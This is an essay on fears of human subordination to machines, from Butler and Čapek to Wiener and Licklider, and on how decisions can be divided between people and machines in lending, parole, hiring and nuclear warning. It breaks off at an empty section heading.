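# Human subordination to machines and hybrid human-machine decision-making

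## The fear of serving machines and the idea of deciding with them

People are subordinate to a machine when they are subject to its decisions and cannot in practice refuse, change or end them. Hybrid human-machine decision-making is any arrangement in which a person and a machine both contribute to a decision. For example, a doctor may read a scan with the help of a diagnostic program, or a bank may let software settle small loans and leave large ones to its staff. Hybrid decision-making seems to offer a way out of subordination because people would benefit from a capable machine and still have a real say in what happens.

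The fear of serving machines is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which treated machinery as a new kingdom of life that had evolved from the lever. In Butler's account, people drove this evolution by keeping the designs that served them. They were also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to become for machines what intellect had been for humans.

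Butler predicted that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race", but he thought subservience had already begun, because every day more men spent their working lives tending machinery. He did not expect the machines to be cruel. People would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better for it, since machines would still need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors.

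Butler's letter is mock-solemn in tone, but it ends with an argument. He calls for the destruction of every machine and adds that if readers find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. The impossibility would prove only that people depend on machines, as they also depend on wells and harvests without being ruled by them. To show servitude, Butler would also have to show that the machines, or someone acting through them, determine what people do.

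Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which opened in Prague early in 1921 and made the word "robot" popular, takes place in a factory that makes artificial workers. Its manager promises a world without poverty or toil. Ten years later a Robot named Radius, whose maker gave him a better brain than the rest, refuses to work and announces, "I want to be master over people." By then people have already lost control, for reasons that have little to do with Radius. Governments have turned Robots into soldiers, and human births have stopped. Universities petition for a limit on production, but the shareholders refuse and manufacturers keep ordering. When the heroine asks whether anyone has demanded a halt, one of the factory's scientists answers that nobody has the courage, because "it's more convenient to get your work done by the Robots". Čapek later told critics that he was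 more interested in men than in Robots, and in these scenes most of the damage comes from the governments and manufacturers that buy them.

In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), the philosopher Günther Anders held that people could become subordinate to machines without the machines revolting or giving orders. He used the term "Promethean shame" for what Grigenti, in *Günther Anders*, describes as the shame people feel before "the embarrassingly high quality" of things they have made. Anders also wrote of a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. His main example was the hydrogen bomb, which people could build but whose effects they could not picture or mourn.

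In *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, an essay prompted by the book's 2025 English translation, Dawsey (2026) objects that Anders blames mechanisation and a general human failing, and so overlooks who owns the machines and what they use them for. Anders's answer about the bomb was that it threatens every class. The objection is stronger for factory work, because somebody chose the speed of the conveyor belt, even though a worker who struggles to keep up may well feel ashamed before the machine.

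In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how this fear could come true. He pointed to checkers programs that adjusted their own strategy from the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener used this example to argue against the popular belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, so people can always step in and change course. Many had dismissed Butler on those grounds.

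The argument then depends on speed, because a machine may finish its task before anyone understands how it is doing it. People steer by feedback, so the power to stop a machine is of little use unless they learn in time that it needs stopping. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles work but the patient cannot sense the position of the limbs, and so cannot stand. In a more everyday example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine can do this kind of damage without being cleverer than people, as the bottle factory shows.

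Wiener also argued by analogy with slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and a clever Greek slave must often have managed a duller Roman master. This argument is weaker, because the Greek had wishes of his own and Wiener does not show that a capable machine must have any. The folk tales in the same article, about genies and enchanted brooms, illustrate nearly the opposite danger, a servant that follows its instructions to the letter.

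### Four fears in one

Between them these writers describe four different conditions, which the fear of "serving machines" usually runs together. Each can occur without the other three.

- Inferiority in ability: the machine is better at some task. A chess player loses every game to a free program on a phone. The player doesn't need the program, takes no instructions from it and can delete it.
- Dependence: people cannot manage without the machine. Someone stores five telephone numbers in a handset, though memorising them would have been easy, and cannot call home when the battery dies. The handset never told its owner to do anything.
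- Taking orders: the machine directs and people comply. A traffic light holds a driver at an empty crossroads at three in the morning. The driver can see better than the light can that nothing is coming, and would get across perfectly well without it. The town can retime it or take it down.
- Collective loss of control: people together can no longer steer what their machines bring about. Navigation apps send hundreds of drivers down the same side street. Every driver knows the main road and is free to ignore the app, yet nobody chose the jam and no driver can end it alone.

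The street is a mild case, because a council can still close it to through traffic. Writers on gradual disempowerment worry about a society in which no institution still has that kind of power.

Subordination, in the sense given at the start, is not the same as any one of these conditions. The chess player is inferior to the machine but entirely free. The driver at the red light obeys a machine but belongs to a public that can change it. Still, the conditions reinforce one another. A machine's greater ability is a reason to hand decisions to it, and after some years, taking them back may be too difficult for anyone to try. Some theorists of freedom set a stricter standard and object to domination, which is exposure to a power that can interfere at will, even if it never does.

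### How far machines have overtaken people

Butler thought it would take "ages" for humans to become inferior to machines. In some kinds of intellectual work it has taken about 160 years, and much of the change is very recent. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little or no human direction, found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

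People and machines are more evenly matched in forecasting, which calls for judgment about messy events. Ben Wilson's "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best forecasting programs on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with a lead of 20 points in spring 2025.

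Machines now outperform people in part of mathematics, do so or nearly do so in forecasting, and will probably overtake them in other work. This does not make people subordinate. A mathematician who reads a machine's proof takes no orders from it, and a forecaster who ties with a program can still disagree with it. But the case for keeping people in the decision has changed. For most purposes, it used to be enough to say that the person knows better. That now has to be shown task by task, and where it can't be, the case must rest on something else, such as the right of those affected to have a say.

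### What people say they fear

People who work beside machines mostly name more immediate worries than philosophers do. In *Categorization of Employees' Fears about Working with Physical Robots*, Salo, Makkonen and Pirkkalainen (2023) asked employees an open question about what fears they had about working with physical robots in their current job in the future. The employees had all used robots at work, and most were in the United Kingdom or the United States. The researchers sorted 391 answers into categories, and a single answer could count towards several.

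| What respondents described | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Losing their job, a changed role, mass unemployment | 165 |
| Breakdowns and unnoticed mistakes | 94 |
| No fears | 65 |
| Injury, hacking, loss of privacy | 61 |
| Unethical uses and poor automated decisions | 45 |
| Less human contact and team spirit | 44 |
| Extra work and cost | 33 |
| Loss of skill, self-worth or up-to-date knowledge | 31 |
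| Robot takeover | 31 |
| War and weapons | 5 |
| Other | 2 |

The largest group fears being unnecessary. This is Čapek's theme more than Butler's, because a person whom the factory no longer needs is not serving its machines. The next largest group complains that robots are not good enough. One respondent found even a simple floor-cleaning robot extremely unreliable. Respondents said little about taking orders from machines. "Takeover" ranged from robots doing all the jobs to robots turning on humanity and leaving people as their "servants". Butler's picture of men tending engines does appear, but among concerns about extra work, where one employee worried about "babysitting the robot".

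Salo and colleagues drew their sample from a paid online panel and warn against generalising from these counts. Their question presupposed that respondents had fears, although 65 people said they had none. They asked about robots with bodies, before the results of 2026. For the wider public, they cite a nationally representative US survey in which almost one person in four reported fears of robots and AI.

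People may worry about their standing relative to machines as well as their livelihoods. Fortuna, Łysiak and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers of Human and Nonhuman Agents' Integration in Positive Hybrid Systems*, surveyed 364 people online about humanoid robots. Those who believed more strongly that humans rank above all other beings tended to hold more negative attitudes towards the robots, and anxiety about AI accounted for part of the link. This correlation does not establish which came first, but it fits with medical research the paper cites, in which people with such beliefs accepted an algorithm more readily as a tool than as a doctor's equal. Some people may therefore object to a machine having the status of a colleague more than to using one.

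### Deciding with the machine

Two months before Wiener's article appeared, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a more hopeful arrangement in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, whose larvae feed inside the tree's fruit. Neither can reproduce without the other. Licklider thought people and computers could form a similar partnership and think better together than people ever had alone.

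Licklider described some large automated systems of the 1950s whose designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, leaving operators to do whatever the machinery could not. He wrote that these people were there "more to help than to be helped". Butler had made the same complaint. A person can be included in a system only to fill a gap in the automation, without benefiting from the arrangement.

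The case for partnership began with a record Licklider kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He spent hours putting six experiments into comparable form, and then saw the answer in seconds. Licklider admitted that one man's record was thin evidence, but it suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations that programs did not cover. Computers would turn hypotheses into testable models, run the calculations and show the results. They might also make elementary evaluations of possible courses of action where the statistics allowed.

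Licklider openly acknowledged that the partnership might be temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but machines might in time outdo the human brain at most of what it does. He put the interim at perhaps 15 years, though he said it "may be 10 or 500". His scheme depends on people and computers being good at different things, so it gives no reason to keep a person in the decision once machines can do the human part too. A defender can reply that choosing goals was never a matter of skill. Even if a bank has software that predicts repayment better than any employee, the bank still has to decide how much risk to take and with whose money. That reply seems right for goals, but it is a much weaker reason to have people judge the results, since the machine may simply be better at that.

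Later designers disagreed about whether the machine should be a colleague or a tool. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces two traditions. Licklider wanted to work with a computer as with a colleague, while the engineer Douglas Engelbart, in 1962, proposed systems of tools that extend a person's abilities. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman sides with Engelbart and asks designers to speak of "supertools" rather than "teammates". Shneiderman also argues that more automation need not mean less control. For example, a digital camera's focus and light readings are highly automated, but the photographer still decides what the picture will be.

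Tong reads Licklider's partnership as one between equals. The 1960 article hardly supports this, since it has people set the goals and do the evaluation, and gives the computer "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. The dispute matters mainly for responsibility, because a user answers for a tool, but it is less clear who answers for a teammate.

Experiments suggest that people care more about holding authority over a decision than about using it. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020) reviews 118 experiments on how people deal with automated agents. Some found that people avoid algorithms, and others found that people rely on them too much. To reconcile these findings, the review sorts the situations by whether authority lay with the person, the machine, or both jointly. It finds that people dislike giving up a decision altogether but readily accept automated advice,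 sometimes more than they should. Most of the experiments predate today's AI systems, and the review is not presented as exhaustive. If the pattern holds, it is a problem for hybrid decision-making, because people can insist on keeping the final say and then approve whatever the machine recommends.

### Delegated, shared and integrated decisions

"Hybrid" is too vague a word for anyone who has to set up such an arrangement, because it covers three forms that divide the work differently. Suppose a baker asks a bank for 20,000 euros to open a shop.

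In a delegated decision, a person or a machine decides the case alone, and a hand-over rule determines which of them gets it. The bank's rule might give software every application below 5,000 euros and loan officers the rest. The baker's application goes to an officer, who reads the file and decides without a verdict from the software. If she had asked for 4,000 euros, the software would have accepted or refused her application without any employee looking at it. The bank's lending as a whole is hybrid, even though software and an officer never judge the same application.

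In a shared decision, the person and the machine handle different parts of the same case. The software confirms the baker's identity, collects her credit history and calculates the monthly payment her expected income could support. The officer judges the business plan, talks to her and decides whether to lend. This is close to Licklider's scheme, in which the machine does the preparatory work and the person makes the evaluation.

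In an integrated decision, a person and a machine judge the same question, and a rule or a person combines their judgments. For example, a bank's software might put a baker's chance of defaulting on a loan at 12 per cent, while the loan officer, after interviewing her, puts it at 6 per cent. If the bank averages the two estimates and lends to anyone below 10 per cent, she gets the loan because her average is 9 per cent. The bank could instead show the officer the software's recommendation and let the officer combine the two judgments. If the officer then rejected the recommendation, that would count as an override.

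The officer's freedom differs across the three forms. Under delegation, he decides freely on the baker's loan but has no say over smaller borrowers' loans. In the shared version, the decision depends on the record the software has compiled, including what it left out. Under the averaging rule, his view counts for half, however strongly he disagrees. The baker takes no part in the decision under any of the forms. Her main concern is whether someone at the bank can review a refusal and has the authority to reverse it.

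## Deciding which decisions people should keep

A bank that chooses among these forms already assumes that software may decide at least part of a loan application. Someone may object to this even if the software is more accurate than the staff. Accuracy is still the place to start, because if people reliably decided better than machines, there would be little to argue about.

### Formulas against experts

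In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. In clinical prediction an expert thinks the case over, while in statistical prediction a fixed formula combines the facts. Meehl compared only how the facts are combined, so a person may still collect them for the formula. The formula did at least as well as the expert in all of the about 20 studies that existed by then, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

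*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas clearly beat experts in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and experts clearly beat formulas in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two performed about equally well. But even when a formula is only as accurate as an expert, it is cheaper and gives the same answer whenever it is given the same information.

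*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes parole interviewers in Pennsylvania whose ratings predicted almost nothing about how prisoners would do after release. Between October 1977 and May 1978, they interviewed 1,035 prisoners and rated each one's prospects and risk of further crime. The parole board reached a final decision in 743 cases and departed from the interviewer's recommendation in only one. About a quarter of the people it released failed within a year, for example by absconding or committing a crime. The ratings' highest correlation with any outcome was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22.

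The formula predicted how parolees turned out better than the interviewers did, but a correlation of 0.22 is weak. The three facts account for about 5 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The comparison may also slightly understate the interviewers' accuracy, because the follow-up left out many of the people they had rated worst. The interviewers had kept those people in prison, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved on parole.

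A study of Hodgkin's disease, which Dawes and colleagues also report, suggests that experts predict less accurately than formulas because they combine information badly, even when they notice what matters. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated the overall severity of each slide. The overall ratings had little to do with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings modestly predicted survival.

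Meehl himself gave the best-known exception. If a formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but a person sees at once that he is unlikely to go. In one intensive-care study, a specialist who had examined the patients made better predictions than a scoring system, perhaps for the same reason. But a later version of the system was better than such specialists at predicting who would survive to leave hospital.

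The broken-leg exception justifies overriding a machine only when a person knows a definite fact that the machine lacks, not when they have a general sense that this case is different. Experts tend to see too many exceptions. In the few settings where researchers had by 1993 let people adjust a formula's answer, the adjusted answers were worse than the formula's. Justified overrides will come up less often as machines take in more of what people can see.

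### What it costs to refuse a better machine

If machines often decide better, insisting on people has victims. The legal scholar Woods, in *Robophobia*, makes this case. Robophobia is Woods's word for a bias against machine deciders, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Society should give a task to whoever makes fewer harmful errors at it, person or machine.
2. At many tasks the machine makes fewer.
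3. People often prefer the person anyway, and the cost falls partly on others.
4. So this preference injures and kills people, and policy should not indulge it.

In 2018, for example, Arizona's governor shut down Uber's self-driving programme after a test car killed a pedestrian, but announced no change of policy in response to the 1,010 deaths that year in crashes involving human drivers. Where self-driving cars are safer, a man who distrusts them and insists on driving imposes the extra risk on everyone he passes as well as himself. Woods would sometimes allow the use of a machine that still performs worse than people if it is likely to outperform them soon.

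It is surely right to compare the machine with its actual alternative, which much public debate fails to do. Some of the evidence is thin, though. Woods cites Tesla's figure of one crash or similar event per 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous features on, against a national average of one crash per 492,000 miles. Tesla compiled its own figure, drivers use such features mainly on motorways, where crashes are rarer, and a person was at the wheel. The proposal to use a machine before it is good enough has a further problem, because the machine will kill some people in the meantime and save different people later.

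Most opponents of machine decisions dispute the first premise. Counting errors requires knowing what an error is, and people disagree about that for some decisions. A score for deciding who gets bail might count as fair if it flags black and white defendants at the same rate, clears them at the same rate, or estimates each person's risk without regard to race. In general, no score can satisfy all three. Woods therefore accepts that where nobody is willing to state the goal openly, "an algorithm is the wrong choice". Woods also allows that people may reasonably refuse an accurate machine if its harms fall on a group that is already badly off, or if it gives its owner too much power. These are large concessions, because most of the case for keeping people in charge concerns goals and power.

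### Decisions that nobody can follow

The philosopher John Danaher worries about what happens to citizens when the machine is good. "Algocracy", in the sense used by Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is government in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part. It does not require a computer to seize power. The argument has two premises:

1. To be legitimate, a public decision procedure must let people take part in it and understand it.
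2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for either.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

"Legitimate" here means having rightful authority to coerce, so the argument covers taxes and trials but not a shop's product recommendations. Danaher's illustration, however, comes from commerce. In some Amazon warehouses, software puts each item on whatever shelf has room, so very different products sit side by side. Workers understand that this is meant to save space and time, but they can't find anything without the route the software plots. Danaher fears that tax enforcement could go the same way, with citizens knowing that a system picks out likely evaders but not why it picked them.

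Danaher argues that even programmers may be unable to understand or control large systems that are built up in layers and trained on data. If the programmers do understand them, citizens are still subject to a small class of experts, which is hardly better. Adding a human reviewer has the same problem, because a reviewer who cannot follow the system has to trust an expert who can.

The first of two stronger replies is that people are opaque too. Judges issue orders without giving reasons, as Woods points out, and the reasons officials do give may be invented afterwards. A formula can be much easier to follow. The University of Oregon's psychology department once told prospective graduate students the formula it used to screen them, along with the chance of admission at various scores, so that those with no chance could save their fee. Dawes and colleagues recall that some critics called this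 "dehumanization", but an applicant could check the result by hand. Danaher's second premise therefore holds for large trained models but not for short formulas.

The other reply concerns the first premise. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only where it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. That seems correct. Few residents have a complaint if a city uses an incomprehensible program to decide which street to resurface first, but if the city uses such a program to stop someone's housing benefit, the claimant cannot show that the decision was mistaken.

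Danaher does not propose dismantling such systems, which may catch more tax evaders and might be less prejudiced than officials. The loss of understanding must be weighed against those gains, so the argument supports caution in coercive decisions but not a ban.

### Choosing, and the right to a human decision

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built the early conversation program ELIZA, wanted to ban computers from making important decisions, even if artificial intelligence proves possible. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, a calculation that can eventually be programmed, from choosing, which is the product of judgment and draws on emotions and other things that can't be reduced to numbers. He argued that important decisions require choosing, that choosing requires compassion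 and wisdom, and that computers will always lack both.

Weizenbaum's distinction between calculation and choice does badly as a claim about prediction. Researchers have split experts' judgments into the part that a simple weighting of the facts can reproduce and the remainder, which would contain any contribution from intuition. Dawes and colleagues report that the remainder was unrelated to accuracy. But the distinction holds if it is about aims. We can calculate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, but someone still has to choose whether to accept a one-in-ten risk so that he can be with his dying mother, and more data about reoffending can't settle that choice.

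The premise that computers will always lack compassion is harder to defend. *The Limits of Computation* connects it with Weizenbaum's view that human thought cannot be reduced to logical functions, and uses that view to interpret ChatGPT. A moral rule based on this premise may not last, because the premise is a forecast about engineering. Human officials do not always show compassion either. For example, a clerk who applies a table of penalties shows none. The argument is a good reason for people to keep weighing aims themselves, but a much weaker reason for a person to handle every case.

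In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They say these are overlooked by those who argue that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. If they are right, a machine could outscore a judge on every measurable outcome and still do only part of the judge's job.

Some people claim a moral right to a human decision, regardless of accuracy. European law already grants a limited version of this right. Shany (2023) examines how advocates have used moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support to justify new human rights, and applies the same tests to the right to a human decision.

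One moral argument for keeping human judges is that judges should be able to change places with the people they judge. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that a verdict can express the values of a community of equals only if the person who gives it could have been the one to receive it. On this view, a machine should not be a judge because it can never be a defendant. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, object that if a society picked its lifetime rulers by lot in childhood, everybody might have been a ruler, yet nobody would call the result democratic. Apart from jurors, few officials today are likely to change places with the people they judge.

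Sparks and Jayaram tentatively suggest a different reason for people to keep some decisions. People can blame or resent an official, who can feel it. People can also complain about a program, but reproaching it is pointless, and its designer is far away and may truthfully say that nobody could have foreseen the result.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq examines the justifications for a right to a human decision and finds each inadequate, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). He proposes a right to better decisions instead, whether people or machines make them. That works well where everyone agrees on what "better" means, but it doesn't resolve disagreements about what a decision should achieve. The right to a human decision is most convincing where a decision condemns someone, as a criminal sentence does, and weak where a decision only measures something. Few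 drivers, for example, feel wronged because a camera rather than a police officer measured their speed.

### Kind masters and officials with moods

Republican political theory (the name has nothing to do with the American party) offers an objection that no improvement in accuracy can meet. Its standard example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere tomorrow, and will probably spend much effort on keeping the master's favour. This is domination. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, which Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies to AI, the dominating party can also interfere with impunity. The argument against machine decisions then runs:

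1. People are unfree while someone else can interfere in their choices at will and without answering for it, even if this never happens.
2. Whoever controls a decision system that people cannot challenge has that power over them.
3. So such a system makes people unfree, however well it treats them.

Sparks and Jayaram apply the same theory to human officials. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has wide discretion, and courts often defer to the officer's view. People who meet that officer therefore depend on another person's will. Software has no will in the relevant sense. Moods and perceived disrespect don't affect it, and it can apply the same published rule to everybody. Replacing the officer's discretion with a program should therefore reduce domination, for the same reason that laws do.

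Sparks and Jayaram argue that even if a program carries out the will of whoever commissioned it, it is better to live under general rules laid down in advance than under an official who decides case by case. They see a real gain in freedom only if the people's representatives authorise the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it uses only factors that all can accept. A bank's private lending algorithm would fail these conditions because it merely encodes the bankers' interests. They also exclude advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, so their argument suits a fixed formula better than an AI agent.

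Their conditions matter because when front-line staff lose discretion, it tends to pass to the people who design the system. The loan officer who once decided about one baker has lost that power to a team that sets a threshold for every baker in the country. *A More Equal Future?* points out that building and using a model involves choosing which social groups' interests come first. Boston Review (2024), discussing the work of the writer Simons, gives the choice of variables and training data as examples, and notes that such choices can reinforce or introduce inequality. Hamilton, who thinks the two arguments are compatible, adds that technology companies are especially hard to hold to account because they operate across borders and change their products faster than states can regulate them.

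The advantage of rules set in advance also depends on the rules staying the same. A supplier can update a model overnight, whereas a legislature has to amend a law in public. However, an auditor can test one threshold far more easily than the habits of a thousand officers. Automation therefore frees people from officials only if they gain some control over those who own and run the system. Otherwise, they are subject to a single authority that is harder to find than the many officials it replaced.

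### Four questions, three decisions

These arguments do not yield a single rule, but four questions can help a great deal in judging whether a machine should be allowed to make a decision.

- **Can someone reverse the decision before it does lasting harm?** The case for the machine rests on averages, which are a good guide when mistakes are many, small and repairable.
- **Do people dispute the aim itself?** If so, they have to settle it themselves, even if a machine then does all the measuring.
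- **Can the people it affects get reasons and an appeal?** Without these, even a benevolent system dominates them.
- **Is there time for a person to act?** Someone who has no time to think is not really deciding, whatever the organisation chart may show.

Formal answers to the third question can mislead. Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, with at least one human referee reviewing each draft and signing it if satisfied. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) reports that the aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A claimant would receive written reasons and a human signature, but a referee can hardly weigh a hearing's worth of evidence in five minutes, so the reasons might not reflect any person's reasoning. An appeal to someone who hears the case afresh would then be worth more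 to the claimant than the signature.

| | Spam filtering | Parole | Launching a nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible? | Yes, if the message goes to a folder | In part: a board can recall a parolee but cannot give back years in prison | No |
| Aim in dispute? | Seldom | Yes: safety, punishment, mercy | Yes |
| Reasons and appeal? | The recipient can retrieve a message; the sender often has no recourse | Possible, if the board provides them | None for the people it would kill |
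| Time for a person? | No, there are too many messages | Yes | Perhaps minutes |

A machine may filter spam on its own because a spam folder, which takes almost no effort to provide, lets people recover legitimate messages. This delegation would not be acceptable if the email provider deleted suspect messages outright, or if a small firm's invoices kept disappearing and nobody at the provider would look into it.

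Parole decisions should be split between a formula and people. The Pennsylvania figures are a strong reason to let a formula estimate risk instead of having interviewers guess at it, preferably a formula short enough to explain to the prisoner. People should still decide how much risk to accept, how much weight to give mercy and punishment, and which of the rival definitions of fairness to use. The board should still hold a hearing, because the prisoner can correct the record or point out an important fact the formula leaves out, such as a recent stroke that has left him unable to walk. The formula explained only about 5 per cent of the variation, so its score is too uncertain for a board to treat as a verdict.

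A nuclear launch is the clearest case for keeping people in charge, though it might not look like one on accuracy alone. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the air-defence forces, judged it a false alarm and later spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". In interviews he also gave a better reason, that nobody starts a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. That reason was a "broken leg", a fact that the warning system did not take into account.

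Woods regards the story as an anecdote that feeds a fear of losing control, and thinks there is little evidence of runaway machines compared with the evidence that machines improve decisions. That is a fair argument about cars, because millions of journeys show how they perform on average. No such record exists for nuclear attacks, and a single mistaken launch could outweigh every correct decision before it. A shortage of time favours the machine elsewhere, but here it makes the machine more dangerous, because an instant response to a false alarm leaves nobody a chance to discover the error. A government that fears having only minutes to decide would do better to protect its forces so that they can survive a first strike and need not respond to a warning at once. It can still use machines to detect attacks. The Soviet warning system raised a false alarm in 1983, but this did no harm because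 Petrov was free to disbelieve it.

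## Choosing how to divide a decision between person and machine

A parole board can divide its decisions between people and a formula in several ways. It could use the formula to estimate each prisoner's risk and leave the verdict to its members. It could also release every prisoner the formula rates as low-risk without a hearing, or count the formula's result as one vote alongside those of five human members. All three arrangements use both people and a machine, but some prisoners would go free under one and stay in prison under another.

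### Four structures

*Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) compares the ways an organisation can combine human and machine decisions. The organisation can delegate the whole decision to the machine, or have the machine and a person decide in sequence, with either going first. It can also combine their decisions by a vote or an average, which the paper calls aggregation.

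They choose between these structures using five factors: how precisely someone can say in advance what a good option looks like, how many options there are, how fast the decision must be made, whether it needs reasons, and whether the same case must get the same answer next time. Carpanese's University of Padua thesis, *Contingent Views on AI Adoption in Organizational Decision Making*, compares delegation and the two sequences on these factors. The entries below for aggregation follow from the design of that structure.

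| Structure | Speed | Number of options | Reasons | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | Fastest | Large | Hard to give | High |
| Machine, then person | Slower | Large at first, small for the person | The person can explain the final choice | Lower |
| Person, then machine | Slower | Small | Hard to give, unless a person reviews the result | Lower if a person reviews the result |
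| Aggregation | As slow as the slowest member | Small, because people must judge every option | Members can explain their own votes | Varies with the people |

Full delegation suits fraud detection, where a card payment has to clear in seconds and the bank can define exactly what it wants to catch. A bank can also delegate only some cases, such as those where the software's confidence passes a threshold. Letting a person go first makes sense when people already know the few options worth considering but need a lot of data to compare them. For example, a retailer's managers might name four towns for a new warehouse and have software simulate two years of deliveries from each. The weakness of this order is that the machine works from whatever people give it, including their prejudices. If the managers left out a fifth town because they disliked it, the software would not simulate deliveries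 from there.

Aggregation avoids that problem if the two judge independently. Carpanese's example is Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm that treated an algorithm called VITAL as a member of its board. The algorithm assessed the numbers, while the human members considered ethics and reputation. In *Human-AI Ensembles*, Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023) argue that combining judgments can help even when neither side is clearly more accurate or good enough alone. This is possible because people and machines tend to make different mistakes.

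*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) analyses a way to combine human and machine judgments that takes little human effort. A person and a machine judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose the machine and both people are each right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The machine and the first person are both right in 64 per cent of cases and disagree in 32 per cent. The second person settles 80 per cent of the disagreements correctly, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the total to about 90 per cent. A majority vote among three such people is equally accurate, but it needs two or three human judgments per case, while the tree needs about 1.3 on average.

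The paper also tested the method on six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfakes, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the human majority vote and cost 28 to 44 per cent less. It improves most on both people and machine when the two are about equally accurate and their decisions are not too closely correlated. A machine trained to copy doctors' past diagnoses may not meet the second condition, because it will have learned some of their mistakes.

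It also matters whether the person and the machine do the same task or different ones. Carpanese describes a survey by Jain, Garg and Khera (2023) in which people responded to descriptions of various arrangements. They reported the least trust when the AI decided first and a person then repeated the task. They found their roles clearest when the person and the AI worked on different tasks at the same time. But Jain and colleagues argue that the work is more efficient and effective when both do the same task at the same time. The survey recorded only reactions to imagined situations, and people may trust an arrangement that produces bad decisions.

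### One hundred applicants

Suppose 100 people apply for a job. Software reads all the applications and shortlists 20, and a manager then picks one. Of the 99 people turned down, the software rejected 80 and the manager 19, though the company can truthfully say that a person made the final decision. Nobody read the 80 applications, so the manager can't spot a mistake among them.

A better manager can't make up for software that filters out the strongest applicant. If the software shortlists the strongest applicant 70 per cent of the time, a manager with perfect judgment will hire that applicant at most 70 per cent of the time. A manager who recognises the strongest applicant in only half of those cases will hire that applicant 35 per cent of the time.

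In the reverse order, the manager reads all 100 applications and chooses 20, and the software picks one of them. Every applicant has a human reader, and the manager can explain the 80 early rejections. However, at six minutes per application, she spends ten hours reading instead of two, and she may well read the last applications less carefully than the first. She must also accept a colleague whom the software chose. If the software gives too much weight to, say, an unbroken employment record, that can still affect its choice among her 20.

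Whether the person or the machine screens first, an applicant needs the approval of both, so either can reject anyone. The second screener chooses only from the applicants who passed the first, so calling the second "the decision-maker" is misleading when the first has already turned down most of them.

Most companies will prefer to let the software filter applications first because it saves so much time. They can make this order safer by restricting the filter to requirements that anyone can check. If a hospital's software removes only people without a nursing licence, the manager loses nobody she could have hired. Where the filter has to assess quality, the company can add five randomly chosen rejected applications to the manager's pile for each vacancy, without marking them. After 20 vacancies, she will have read 100 of them. If she often prefers them to the shortlisted ones, either the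 filter is poor or its criteria differ from her view of what the job needs.

### Lists of strengths and levels of automation

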